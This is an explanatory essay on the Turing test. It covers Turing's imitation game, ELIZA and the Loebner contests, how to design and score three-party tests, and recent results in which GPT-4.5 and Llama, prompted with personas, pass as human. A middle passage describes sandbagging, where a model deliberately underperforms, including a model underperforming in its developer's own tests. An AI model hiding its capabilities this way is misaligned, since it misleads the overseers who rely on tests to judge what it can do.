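# Whether a Chatbot Can Pass as Human, and How to Tell Whether a Hidden System Can Do More Than the Public One

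## What Turing proposed, and three ways a system can be hidden

The Turing test is a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in typed conversation. The English mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the imitation game, and philosophers, contest organisers and psychologists have since produced many versions. For decades the programs were weak, and the interesting results were about the judges. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue text. A user steers an LLM with a prompt, the text it has to continue. Whoever runs the chatbot can add instructions to the prompt that the user never sees, such as to play a human. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) records that people still disagree about whether LLMs have passed the test.

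A machine that passes as human has hidden from its questioner that it is a machine. A system, or the people behind it, might also hide how much it can do. These are separate kinds of concealment, though they are easy to confuse.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" and within a paragraph replaced it with a question about a game. Answering the original question would require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed ordinary usage, the answer would come down to an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

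At first the game has no machine in it. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is which. The man tries to make C answer wrongly. If C asks about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help, since the man can type the same words. Both answer in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that C can't identify them by their voices.

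A machine now takes the man's part. Turing replaced his original question with whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. Jack Copeland, a philosopher and editor of Turing's writings, points out in his introduction to the paper that the man-woman game is therefore part of the scoring, because the machine's success rate is compared with that of a human deceiver. Some commentators have concluded that the machine must impersonate a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, because Turing later in the paper gives B's part to a man, and in a 1952 radio discussion he spoke of the machine pretending to be a man. In the best-known version, the players' sex doesn't matter, and the interrogator has to tell one human from one machine.

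Turing chose conversation because it separates intellectual from physical abilities and can cover almost any subject. A machine isn't penalised for failing in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane, and his sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. He also saw that the game could be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that should be called thinking but lose because it does it so differently from a man. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play the game well. He therefore treated success as good grounds for saying that a machine thinks, but did not take failure as proof that it doesn't.

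Turing at one point calls the hidden players "witnesses", a convenient word for both humans and machines. In a three-party test, the interrogator questions one human witness and one machine witness and must say which is the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator questions a single witness and must say whether it is human. Both forms go back to Turing. His 1950 paper compares the game without player B to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In 1952 he described a jury whose members each question one hidden player. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he also saw that jurors afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. The three-party form prevents this because the interrogator must choose one of the witnesses as the human. *A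 Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes it as the harder and more rigorous form, and the only one for which Turing explicitly gave a benchmark.

### A forecast is not a pass mark

Turing believed that in about fifty years, or by about 2000, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) to play the game well. He predicted that an average interrogator would then have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

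An interrogator who is right at most 70% of the time is wrong at least 30% of the time. Many people have since read that 30% as the mark a machine must reach. *What Next?*, a list of research goals for information technology, says that a computer passes if it can fool the judge 30% of the time. Some of these readings have a basis in Turing's own words, since he introduced the forecast as his belief about the "more accurate form" of his question. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) lists the forecast as one of several successive wordings he gave to that question.

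But this reading is hard to defend. The sentence opens with "I believe", and next to it is another forecast, that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Nobody reads that forecast as a rule of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the test from the prediction, and treats the percentage and the length of the conversation as settings that an experimenter can adjust. Turing didn't set a duration for the test or a number of games. The condition for a pass that Copeland quotes from the 1952 discussion is only that the pretence be "reasonably convincing", with no figure given.

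The 30% figure is also a low bar. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time is right more than twice as often as wrong, while one who tossed a coin in a three-party test would be right half the time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) calls the 30% benchmark arbitrary and prefers 50%, where interrogators do no better than chance.

Turing's later remarks also suggest that his forecast for 2000 described a good showing over five minutes, not a pass. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, writing in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, reports that in the 1952 broadcast he expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. He may have grown more cautious in two years, but if the earlier forecast didn't describe a pass, the two statements are consistent.

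### What lenient judges let through

Several programs persuaded people that they could hold a sensible conversation long before any program could. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the earliest famous one, ELIZA, in the 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant ELIZA to be a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and did not intend to invent the chatbot.

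Weizenbaum (1966) explained how his program ELIZA works, hoping to dispel its magic. The program scans a typed sentence for keywords, some of which outrank others, and picks one. It then tries that keyword's patterns until one fits, splits the sentence accordingly, and puts a piece of it into a stock reply. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits a pattern with "you" and "me" and any words in between. The program discards the opening, keeps "hate", and prints "What makes you think I hate you", without using the meaning of "hate" at any step. If it finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or reworks something the user typed earlier.

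Weizenbaum gave the program the role of a psychotherapist, which made its lack of knowledge less noticeable. A psychiatrist is one of the few people who can converse while appearing to know almost nothing about the world. If you tell a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and the answer is "Tell me about boats", you assume the psychiatrist has a reason for saying it. Users supply the knowledge and insight themselves and then credit the program with them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) calls this tendency the ELIZA effect, a name it takes from Douglas Hofstadter.

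ELIZA's users, however, were not interrogators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Turing's test requires a program to pass as human when questioned by someone who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine. People who aren't looking for a machine are bad at noticing one, so fooling them is weak evidence that a program could fool people who are.

Judges in the Loebner Prize contest knew to watch for programs, but the rules limited how they could question the players. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held in Boston in November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The organisers thought no program had any chance in an unrestricted test, so they confined each conversation to one topic, forbade the judges "trickery or guile", and used a newspaper advertisement to recruit judges with no special knowledge of computing.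 Equipment failures reduced the number of human players from four to two, alongside six programs, and cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each of the ten judges ranked all eight players from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

Five judges thought the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, was human. Three thought a woman who conversed about Shakespeare was a machine, at least one of them because they believed no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Yet the program worked largely by repeating the judges' sentences with the pronouns changed, as ELIZA had done, and it often got the pronouns wrong.

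The official topic of Weintraub's program was "whimsical conversation", and Shieber thought this explained its success. Because whimsy is a style rather than a subject, even a nonsensical reply counted as staying on topic. He called the trick "PARRY's finesse", after PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who compared PARRY's transcripts with those of real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart, and a common explanation is that people expect non sequiturs from a paranoid patient. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules forbade.

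The scoring also helped the programs. The organisers had told the judges that at least two of the players were human, and after the breakdown there were exactly two. A judge who called one of them a machine therefore had to call some machine a human. Shieber thought this might account for one or two of the errors. Ten judges is also a very small sample. A program that fools 30% of judges on average would fool five or more out of ten about 15% of the time by chance.

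Later contests lifted the restriction on topics, but programs still used PARRY's trick. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the 1998 winner played a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island who was using the web to call for rescue. According to *Variations of the Turing Test* (2009), the record at that time belonged to a program named Elbot, which fooled three of twelve interrogators.

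The most publicised case came in 2014, at an event at the Royal Society in London. The program Eugene Goostman, which its programmers presented as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* describes this as the first time a machine passed the Turing test. That is true only if Turing's forecast of 30% is treated as a pass mark, since 33% is well short of half. The result is weak evidence even as a check on the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the trial was very small and that other programs, including Cleverbot in 2011, had done as well or better in earlier one-off events.

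Turing's rules allowed the program to pose as a boy. He had said that the machine might use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human, and Proudfoot includes pretending to be a foreigner among them, though she denies that Goostman passed. But the persona made the program's mistakes weaker evidence that it was a machine. Judges would be suspicious if an adult native speaker missed a common reference or wrote a clumsy sentence, but a judge who believes the writer is a child using a second language will excuse most of the mistakes that could expose the program.

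### Three ways a system can be hidden

The Goostman chatbot's persona hid its weaknesses. Some people worry about the opposite, that a system is more capable than it appears to the public, and they may have any of three situations in mind.

One possibility is that a system already open to the public has more capability than a given test or conversation brings out, where capability means what it can do under the best conditions anyone could give it. This can happen without any deceit. A developer may add safeguards, the refusal training and filters that stop a released model from doing some of what it can do. An operator may prompt the model to write like a bored teenager. Or perhaps nobody has yet found the prompt, tools or further training that would bring the ability out, which is work that researchers call elicitation. Deliberate underperformance, whether by the model or its developer,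 is usually called sandbagging. Turing described a harmless instance, in which a machine programmed for his game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose to confuse the interrogator.

Another possibility is that a known developer has built, and perhaps uses internally, an unreleased model stronger than the one it sells. The public chatbot may be showing its full ability in every conversation, because the stronger model is a separate one. Some gap between the two is ordinary, since a developer has to finish and test a model before selling it. An outsider would want to know how large the gap is and how long it has lasted.

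The remaining possibility is a secret project to build advanced AI, whose backers conceal that it exists. It may have no product and no known developer. The "public face" is then the whole visible industry, and the claim is that someone has surpassed it unnoticed.

The evidence an outsider can gather depends on what they can access. A tester can run experiments on a released system. With an unreleased model, the tester knows whom to ask but has no access to the model, so the evidence has to come from the developer or from people who can see its internal work. With a secret project, an investigator has nobody to ask and has to look for the traces that large projects leave in the outside world.

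Evidence for one of these claims therefore does little to support the others. Someone who coaxes an unexpectedly brilliant answer out of a public chatbot learns about that chatbot, but not about what else its maker has built. A company that admits to having a stronger internal model has not admitted that its public model sandbags. The situations can also occur together. An unreleased model might underperform in its own developer's tests, so even a developer that disclosed everything it knew would understate what it has.

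## Setting up a Turing test and scoring it

Turing left most of the practical details of his test open, including how to recruit and reward the players and how they should take turns. Three recent experiments, all three-party tests, handled these details quite differently. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran more than a thousand five-minute games with students in San Diego and workers from the online platform Prolific, and then 396 fifteen-minute games. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible at a New Zealand university. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish.

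### Two parties or three

In a three-party test, interrogators can compare the machine with a real person instead of relying on their own idea of how people chat. In a two-party test, they may also not know how common machines are, and an interrogator who assumes that nearly everyone is human will pass nearly every machine.

*BEAGLE* (2026) shows how a machine's pass rate can mislead when it is considered alone. The paper describes an LLM system that imitates students learning to program. In its Turing-style test, 71 raters watched replays of code being written and judged whether each was real or machine-made. They judged 56.6% of the machine's replays to be real, but they also judged only 62.2% of the real students' replays to be real, so they were mostly just inclined to answer "real".

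*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) corrects for this by averaging two rates, the share of humans that judges call human and the share of machines they call machines. A judge who calls everyone human scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. The average for the raters in *BEAGLE* is 52.8%. The correction works only if the experimenter includes human witnesses and reports the verdicts on them.

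Two-party tests are cheaper, and they resemble what happens online, where a stranger writes to you and you have no known human to compare them with. They also scale well. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Human or Not?*, an online game of two-minute chats, collected over ten million conversations in its first month. But Jones and Bergen argue that doing well in a two-party test shows that a machine is easy to mistake for a human, while winning half its three-party games shows that it is indistinguishable from one.

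### The human witness and the interrogator

In a three-party game, the machine competes against a particular person, so it looks better when that person is bored or hasn't understood the task. Temtsin and colleagues asked all players to state their role before the game and had them practise on a dummy program with a few stock replies. They still discarded 8 of 84 games because someone had misunderstood their role. They also excluded games between people who knew each other.

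Jones and Bergen drew witnesses and interrogators from the same pool and assigned the roles at random, so students questioned students. This gave interrogators some shared knowledge to ask about, such as where people eat lunch on campus, and may be why the students did better than the Prolific workers. To keep the contest fair, the machine's prompt included facts the humans would know, such as the current psychology courses.

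Participants received course credit, a small payment or voucher, or a chance at one of four €50 gift cards. None of the three papers describes a bonus for playing well. Paying a bonus to witnesses who convince the interrogator and to interrogators who judge correctly would be a cheap improvement, and Jones and Bergen list incentives as something still to test. They also wonder whether the human witnesses would have matched the best machine if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Segersven and Henttonen had each participant interrogate in one game while acting as a witness in another, on the same screen. That halves the number of people needed but divides their attention.

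Who should ask the questions depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If the worry is that ordinary people will be fooled, ordinary people should ask them. Turing also said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines, so Temtsin and colleagues kept computer scientists and philosophers out of their machine games. But lay interrogators can't establish that no detectable difference exists, because someone more skilled might find one. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of LLMs nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy, but their volunteers were not specialists and had no practice with feedback, so the result is weak evidence about what a trained interrogator could do.

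### Minutes, turns and typing speed

Turing tests customarily last five minutes because of Turing's forecast. That allows only a short conversation. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the median conversation had eight messages, probably about four questions and four answers. Temtsin and colleagues set no limit, and their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to decide between a human and a machine. The researchers recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes, or 24 to 34 if the experimenter also runs Turing's original game between a man and a woman.

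They found no sign that longer games led to more correct verdicts. This doesn't show that a time limit is harmless, because their interrogators chose when to stop. Interrogators who are sure will stop early, so the long games may be the harder ones. The fifteen-minute games of Jones and Bergen are a better check because nobody could end them early, and the median conversation rose to 22 messages.

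A test's length in minutes can also be a misleading guide to how thorough it was, so it helps to know the number of questions too. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but interrogators asked only about five questions each. They spent the rest of the time answering someone else's questions, explaining their verdicts and waiting.

Most experimenters make participants take turns, one message at a time. Di Maio and colleagues object that people often send several messages in a row and interrupt themselves when they chat. In their TuringHotel, people and LLMs talked freely for three minutes in anonymous rooms of four. The machines, all fairly small models, each sent about 3.5 times as many messages as a human did, and their messages were over three times as long. Only 17 people took part, but the problem is clear. Free chat tests whether a machine can judge when to speak and when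 to stop, which is part of passing as human, but it may also let interrogators identify a machine just by how much it writes, without learning anything about what it can say. Strict turns prevent this, but they don't test a machine's timing.

Speed is a similar giveaway. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of comparisons between brains and artificial networks, notes that ChatGPT may seem inhuman because it replies too quickly and makes too few spelling mistakes. Jones and Bergen's software delayed each reply according to the number of characters in the messages. Temtsin and colleagues told the model in its prompt to pause before answering, but a prompt alone can't delay a reply, because an LLM only produces text and the surrounding software controls when to send it. If nothing else slowed the replies, some interrogators may have identified the machine by its speed.

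Segersven and Henttonen removed timing as a clue by showing both answers at once. They also told the model how long the human's answer was and asked it to match that length. This prevents interrogators from judging by length, but deciding how much to say is part of talking like a person, and the model was given the human's decision. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that this may have helped the model and that they don't know by how much.

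### Who writes the persona prompt

Without a prompt, an LLM would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. Jones and Bergen therefore compared two prompts. The bare prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the game's instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character who was young, introverted and familiar with internet culture, and who used slang. With the persona, the win rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 rose from 36% to 73%, so a pass or fail applies to a model and its prompt together.

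The researchers chose this persona in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models, then ran new games with it. The new games are essential because if an experimenter tries many combinations and reports the best score from those same games, part of that score will be luck.

A hand-written prompt can also make a model less likely to pass. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at their university, to make frequent grammatical errors and to "answer in formal language for up to two sentences". Formal language is odd for a student chatting with another student. The researchers checked the prompt in a short trial conversation but don't report comparing it with others, so it might be partly responsible for the model's failure. A model that fails with one prompt might pass with another, and a pass with any permitted prompt shows that the model can pass under those conditions.

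Segersven and Henttonen tried to keep the researcher's skill from affecting the result. They told ChatGPT 5.2 that they were organising a Turing test as part of a study of language and culture, and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. They used its suggestion in every game, adding only the instruction about length. The suggested prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone. This persona was to seem ordinary, not intelligent or helpful, with unfinished sentences, small hesitations and the occasional inconsistency. It could forget details or dodge a question, and should avoid lists, balanced arguments, constant friendly validation and understanding everything too quickly.

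This lets other researchers put the same request to another model or in another language, and any difference in the results will depend less on someone's skill at writing personas. It also tests whether the model can work out what it takes to appear human, which a researcher's prompt can't test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as suggesting that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. ChatGPT 5.2, at least, gave a sensible answer when asked, and with that prompt it met the Finnish experiment's criterion for a pass.

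The method has limits. The researchers still wrote the request. A model may also give a different prompt each time it gets the same request, so an exact replication still needs the published prompt. A recent model's training text may include accounts of earlier Turing tests, in which case some of the persona is still the work of earlier researchers. Segersven and Henttonen did not compare the model's prompt with one written by a researcher, so nobody knows which would have done better.

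### The win rate and the identification ratio

The simplest score for a three-party test is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. If the machine wins 73% of its games, the interrogators' accuracy is 27%. Guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

Segersven and Henttonen used a score from sociology, where researchers have long run imitation games to see whether an outsider can pass as a member of a group. Interrogators choose a witness and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. Any verdict with a confidence of 1 counts as undecided, whichever witness it names. The identification ratio is then

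(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 at chance and −1 if every verdict is wrong. If there are no undecided verdicts, the machine's win rate *W* is the share of verdicts that are incorrect, and the correct share is 1 − *W*. The ratio is the correct share minus the incorrect share, which is 1 − 2*W*, so *W* = (1 − ratio) / 2. A win rate of 73% gives a ratio of −0.46.

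The same conversion counts each undecided verdict as half a win. The Finnish interrogators gave 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided final verdicts. This gives a ratio of 1/36, or about 0.03, which converts to a win rate of 48.6%.

Recoding hesitant verdicts as undecided can hide some of the interrogators' skill. Suppose that in 36 games, 6 interrogators are confident and correct, and the other 30 are unsure but pick the right witness 20 times. Together they are right in 26 games, for a ratio of 0.44. Recoding the unsure verdicts lowers the ratio to 0.17, much closer to a pass. This can't have mattered much in Finland, where only three verdicts were undecided, but a report should give the score both ways.

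Experimenters also need to choose a benchmark. Turing compared the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, and Temtsin and colleagues ran that game. Interrogators identified the players correctly in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. Since this didn't differ significantly from 50%, the researchers suggest that later experimenters could use 50% instead of running the game again. That may be reasonable as a convention, but with only 37 games, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 59%.

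### Why "not different from chance" is weak evidence

Segersven and Henttonen decided in advance that the model would pass if the interrogators' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Jones and Bergen's central test was similarly whether the win rate was significantly below 50%. A difference from chance is statistically significant if guessing alone would rarely produce one that large, usually less than 5% of the time. A result that isn't significant is consistent with guessing, but it may also be consistent with considerable skill.

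In 36 games, interrogators could pick the right witness 23 times (64%) without the usual tests finding a significant difference from chance. If their true accuracy were 60%, roughly three in four experiments of this size, or more, would fail to detect a difference from chance. If a machine passes whenever the test finds no significant difference, running fewer games makes it more likely to pass.

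GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt won 32 of its 76 games against the Prolific workers, so the workers were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Jones and Bergen did not call this a robust pass because the same model clearly failed with the students. A researcher who had run only the Prolific games could have reported a pass.

Inattentive interrogators also produce a machine win rate near 50%. Jones and Bergen checked for this by including ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, as a control. If interrogators couldn't pick out the human even against ELIZA, their failure against a better machine wouldn't be evidence that it seemed human. ELIZA won 31 of 133 five-minute games (23%) and 16 of 95 longer ones (17%), both far enough below half to rule out pure guessing.

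This shows that the interrogators could detect a crude machine, but not that they would notice a subtle difference. If careful interrogators always caught ELIZA and the rest guessed at random, a win rate of 23% would mean that 46% of the verdicts were guesses. If the careful interrogators could spot a better machine 70% of the time, overall accuracy would then be only about 61%. This estimate is probably too low, since many people who chose ELIZA had a reason, such as believing that no AI would be so rude.

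A control closer in quality to the machine being tested is more informative. GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt partly serves as one. It won only 28% of its games against the students, so they could detect a modern LLM, not just an old chatbot. Segersven and Henttonen had no control system, and they acknowledge that the ratio alone can't distinguish skilful imitation from poor judging. Temtsin and colleagues hardly needed one, because 36 of their 37 interrogators identified the machine.

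### How many games it takes

A win rate should come with a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true win rates that fit the results. For *n* separate games and a win rate *p*, the interval extends on either side by about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games across the two groups, or 73%. The formula gives a margin of about 5.5 points either way, so the interval runs from about 67% to 78%. The experiment therefore included enough games to rule out chance as the explanation.

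For 36 games and a win rate near 50%, the formula gives a margin of about 16 points either way, so the interrogators' true accuracy could be anything from about a third to two thirds. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 384 games. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many.

The formula assumes that verdicts are independent, which is false when the same interrogator plays several games. Some interrogators are better than others, and some are misled by the same fixed idea every time, so a tenth game with one person adds less information than a first game with someone new. If each interrogator plays *m* games, a common correction divides the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* measures how alike one person's verdicts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 32 people play 12 games each and *r* is 0.1, their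 384 games count as about 183 independent games, and the margin widens from 5 points to about 7.

Experimenters can avoid much of the problem. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt only once, although the same human witnesses could appear in more than one game. Segersven and Henttonen had 36 final verdicts and 178 verdicts on single questions, and they averaged the single-question verdicts for each person before running statistical tests on them.

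### Equivalence testing

To show that interrogators can't tell a machine from a human, an experimenter has to show that any skill they have is too small to matter. Equivalence testing does this by assuming that the difference from chance is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Before the games, the experimenter chooses a margin, say 10 points either side of 50%. Afterwards they run two one-sided tests, one of whether the true win rate is 40% or less and one of whether it is 60% or more. They can claim equivalence only if the data reject both possibilities. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 40% and 60%.

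A machine can no longer pass just because the experiment is small. With 36 games, the 90% interval extends almost 14 points either way, so even an 18 to 18 split would fail. An indistinguishable machine would need about 214 games to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 10 points, and about 860 with a margin of 5.

*BEAGLE* reports both a difference test and an equivalence test. Its raters were right in 450 of 852 judgements, or 52.8%, which was not quite significantly different from chance (p = 0.053). The equivalence test used *d′*, which measures how well people tell two things apart, corrected for any tendency to favour one answer. It is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart. The margin was 0.3 either way, and a *d′* of 0.3 corresponds to an unbiased rater who is right about 56% of the time. The estimate was 0.15, and the harder of the two one-sided tests for equivalence succeeded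 (p = 0.038).

This argument is stronger than merely failing to find a difference, but it is fragile. Each rater made 12 judgements on average, and the reported standard error (the measure of uncertainty behind the test) is calculated as if all 852 judgements were independent. A standard error about 8% larger would have overturned the result.

The choice of margin can also be abused, since a wide enough margin makes almost any machine count as equivalent to a human. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which examines what language models can report about their own computation, avoids the choice by giving the tightest margin that the data support. It also points out that with more than eleven thousand trials, a difference far too small to matter will still count as statistically significant. For the 36 Finnish games, the tightest margin is about 15 points, so they support the claim that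 interrogators were right between 35% and 65% of the time, which is much weaker than the claim that they "could not tell".

GPT-4.5's 73% would fail this test with any sensible margin because it is too high. If interrogators consistently take the machine for the human, they are responding to some difference between the two, and someone who knew the pattern could reverse the verdicts and be right 73% of the time. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that Turing's test is about whether people can distinguish the witnesses, not how often they misidentify them. On that reading, a machine that is mistaken for the human too often also fails in a sense.

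Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem in a chat, so interrogators could pick one real person over another as the human more than half the time. Their answer seems more useful to anyone worried about deception, who needs only a one-sided test showing that interrogators don't beat chance by more than the margin. Someone who claims that a machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's needs a two-sided test, which must also show that interrogators don't fall below chance by more than the margin.

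### Checking a claim that a machine has passed

- Find out whether the interrogators knew that a machine might be present, and whether they compared it with a human. If it was a two-party test, look for their verdicts on real people.
- Look up who the human witnesses were and what reason they had to try.
- Count the questions as well as the minutes.
- Read the prompt, and check that the reported games came after the researchers had chosen it.
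- See whether a weaker machine failed with the same interrogators.
- Work out the interval from the number of games, and widen it if the same people played repeatedly.
- If "passed" means "not significantly different from chance", look for an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance. If there isn't one, ask how much skill the games could have missed.

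## Whether current chatbots pass

Some current chatbots pass a short three-party test if prompted to play a human character. The main evidence comes from Jones and Bergen, whose experiment was far larger than the New Zealand and Finnish ones. In New Zealand, interrogators caught the machine almost every time. Differences in which model played, what its prompt told it to do, and whether the judges could ask questions explain most of the apparent contradiction.

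### Five-minute games in San Diego

Jones and Bergen released their first results as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal *PNAS* published the full paper in May 2026. The 284 players in the five-minute games were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, whose average age was 21, and 158 Prolific workers, whose average age was 39. Each person was due to play eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The paper's results cover 1,023 games, though the counts in its methods section add up to 1,021.

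The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. These are their win rates:

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, bare prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

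With the persona, GPT-4.5 won well over half its games in both groups, so its pass doesn't depend on treating "no significant difference" as proof of equality.

Llama's result is less clear. It passed with the Prolific workers, but its result with the students is undecided. Its overall 56%, close to a tie with the humans, averages a clear win with the workers and 45% with the students, and the gap between the two groups is too large to put down to chance. Jones and Bergen count the student games as a pass because 45% was not significantly below half. But 108 games are too few to rule out that students would pick the right witness more than 60% of the time.

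The students were better than the Prolific workers at spotting each of the six machines. This may be because they shared knowledge of campus life, or because of the machines' persona, a 19-year-old who used slang. Students were comparing the machine with people of about that age, while Prolific workers were usually comparing it with someone much older, and some may have found a chatty teenager more obviously human than a polite 40-year-old. The experiment wasn't designed to test this.

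GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. This may be because many people knew by 2025 what a chatbot sounds like, so a fluent, helpful answer could reveal the machine, and ELIZA didn't sound like that. The table doesn't show that GPT-4o can't pass, because it was tested only without the persona. Jones and Bergen mention an earlier two-party test in which GPT-4o did have a persona, and interrogators judged it human 77% of the time.

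### Fifteen-minute games

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 more Prolific workers and games that always lasted fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), Llama won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 17%. Interrogators again did no better than chance against either modern model. The difference between GPT-5's win rate and 50% was barely significant after correcting for multiple tests.

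GPT-5's 59% is well below GPT-4.5's 73%, but the gap doesn't measure how much the extra ten minutes helped the interrogators, because the model changed too. Llama and ELIZA, which played in both versions, give a better comparison. Since all the fifteen-minute players came from Prolific, the right baseline is the Prolific column of the table. Llama fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could be chance, but together they suggest that more time helps interrogators somewhat.

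The paper's own analyses of game length gave mixed results. In the five-minute experiment, interrogators in longer games were better at catching Llama and worse at catching ELIZA. In the fifteen-minute experiment, the number of messages made no difference. Even if the drop of about ten points is real, it wasn't enough to make interrogators better than chance against Llama.

Outside researchers can't repeat the most striking result, because OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5. They can repeat Llama's, because Meta lets anyone download the model. This also means that no company can cut off access to Llama, which passes, at least with online workers.

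### A test in Finnish

Before the experiment, Segersven and Henttonen registered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail. Models learn from much less Finnish than English, and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language, the training text may not show how people chat. Finns also use AI more than most Europeans do, so they might recognise its style. Earlier imitation games had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who grew up in Finland, had trouble passing as majority Finns.

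The 36 interrogators, recruited through Tampere University in May 2026, nevertheless picked the right witness in only 17 games (47%). Their verdicts on single questions were no better, with 66 correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and those who judged by language were wrong more often than right. Colloquial Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be the model's weakness, was one of the main reasons people believed it was human.

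There were too few games to show that interrogators had no skill, but enough to rule out detection rates anywhere near the rates above 90% that some earlier experiments found. The games also show that the San Diego result isn't limited to English or to American interrogators.

### Tests that machines failed

Jones and Bergen cite two three-party tests in which interrogators correctly identified older LLMs more than 90% of the time. These were the New Zealand experiment with GPT-4-Turbo and a test by Restrepo Echavarría.

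*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* describes a similar failure in a live three-party test of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. A phone app randomly limited each interrogator to 1, 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each question went to both a human and the model. The interrogators identified the human every time.

Machines have also done badly at speech. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply aloud, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Volunteers went to a studio and recorded conversations with the systems, usually lasting 20 to 60 seconds. Players of an online game then listened to the recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human or machine. By September 2025, 397 players had made 2,968 judgements.

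Players judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, so they weren't calling everyone a machine. The systems scored this low even though the researchers had removed some of the clues that could identify them. The researchers evened out pauses and volume, and left out conversations in which a system revealed what it was. They also dropped many of the human conversations with interruptions, because most of the systems couldn't interrupt naturally.

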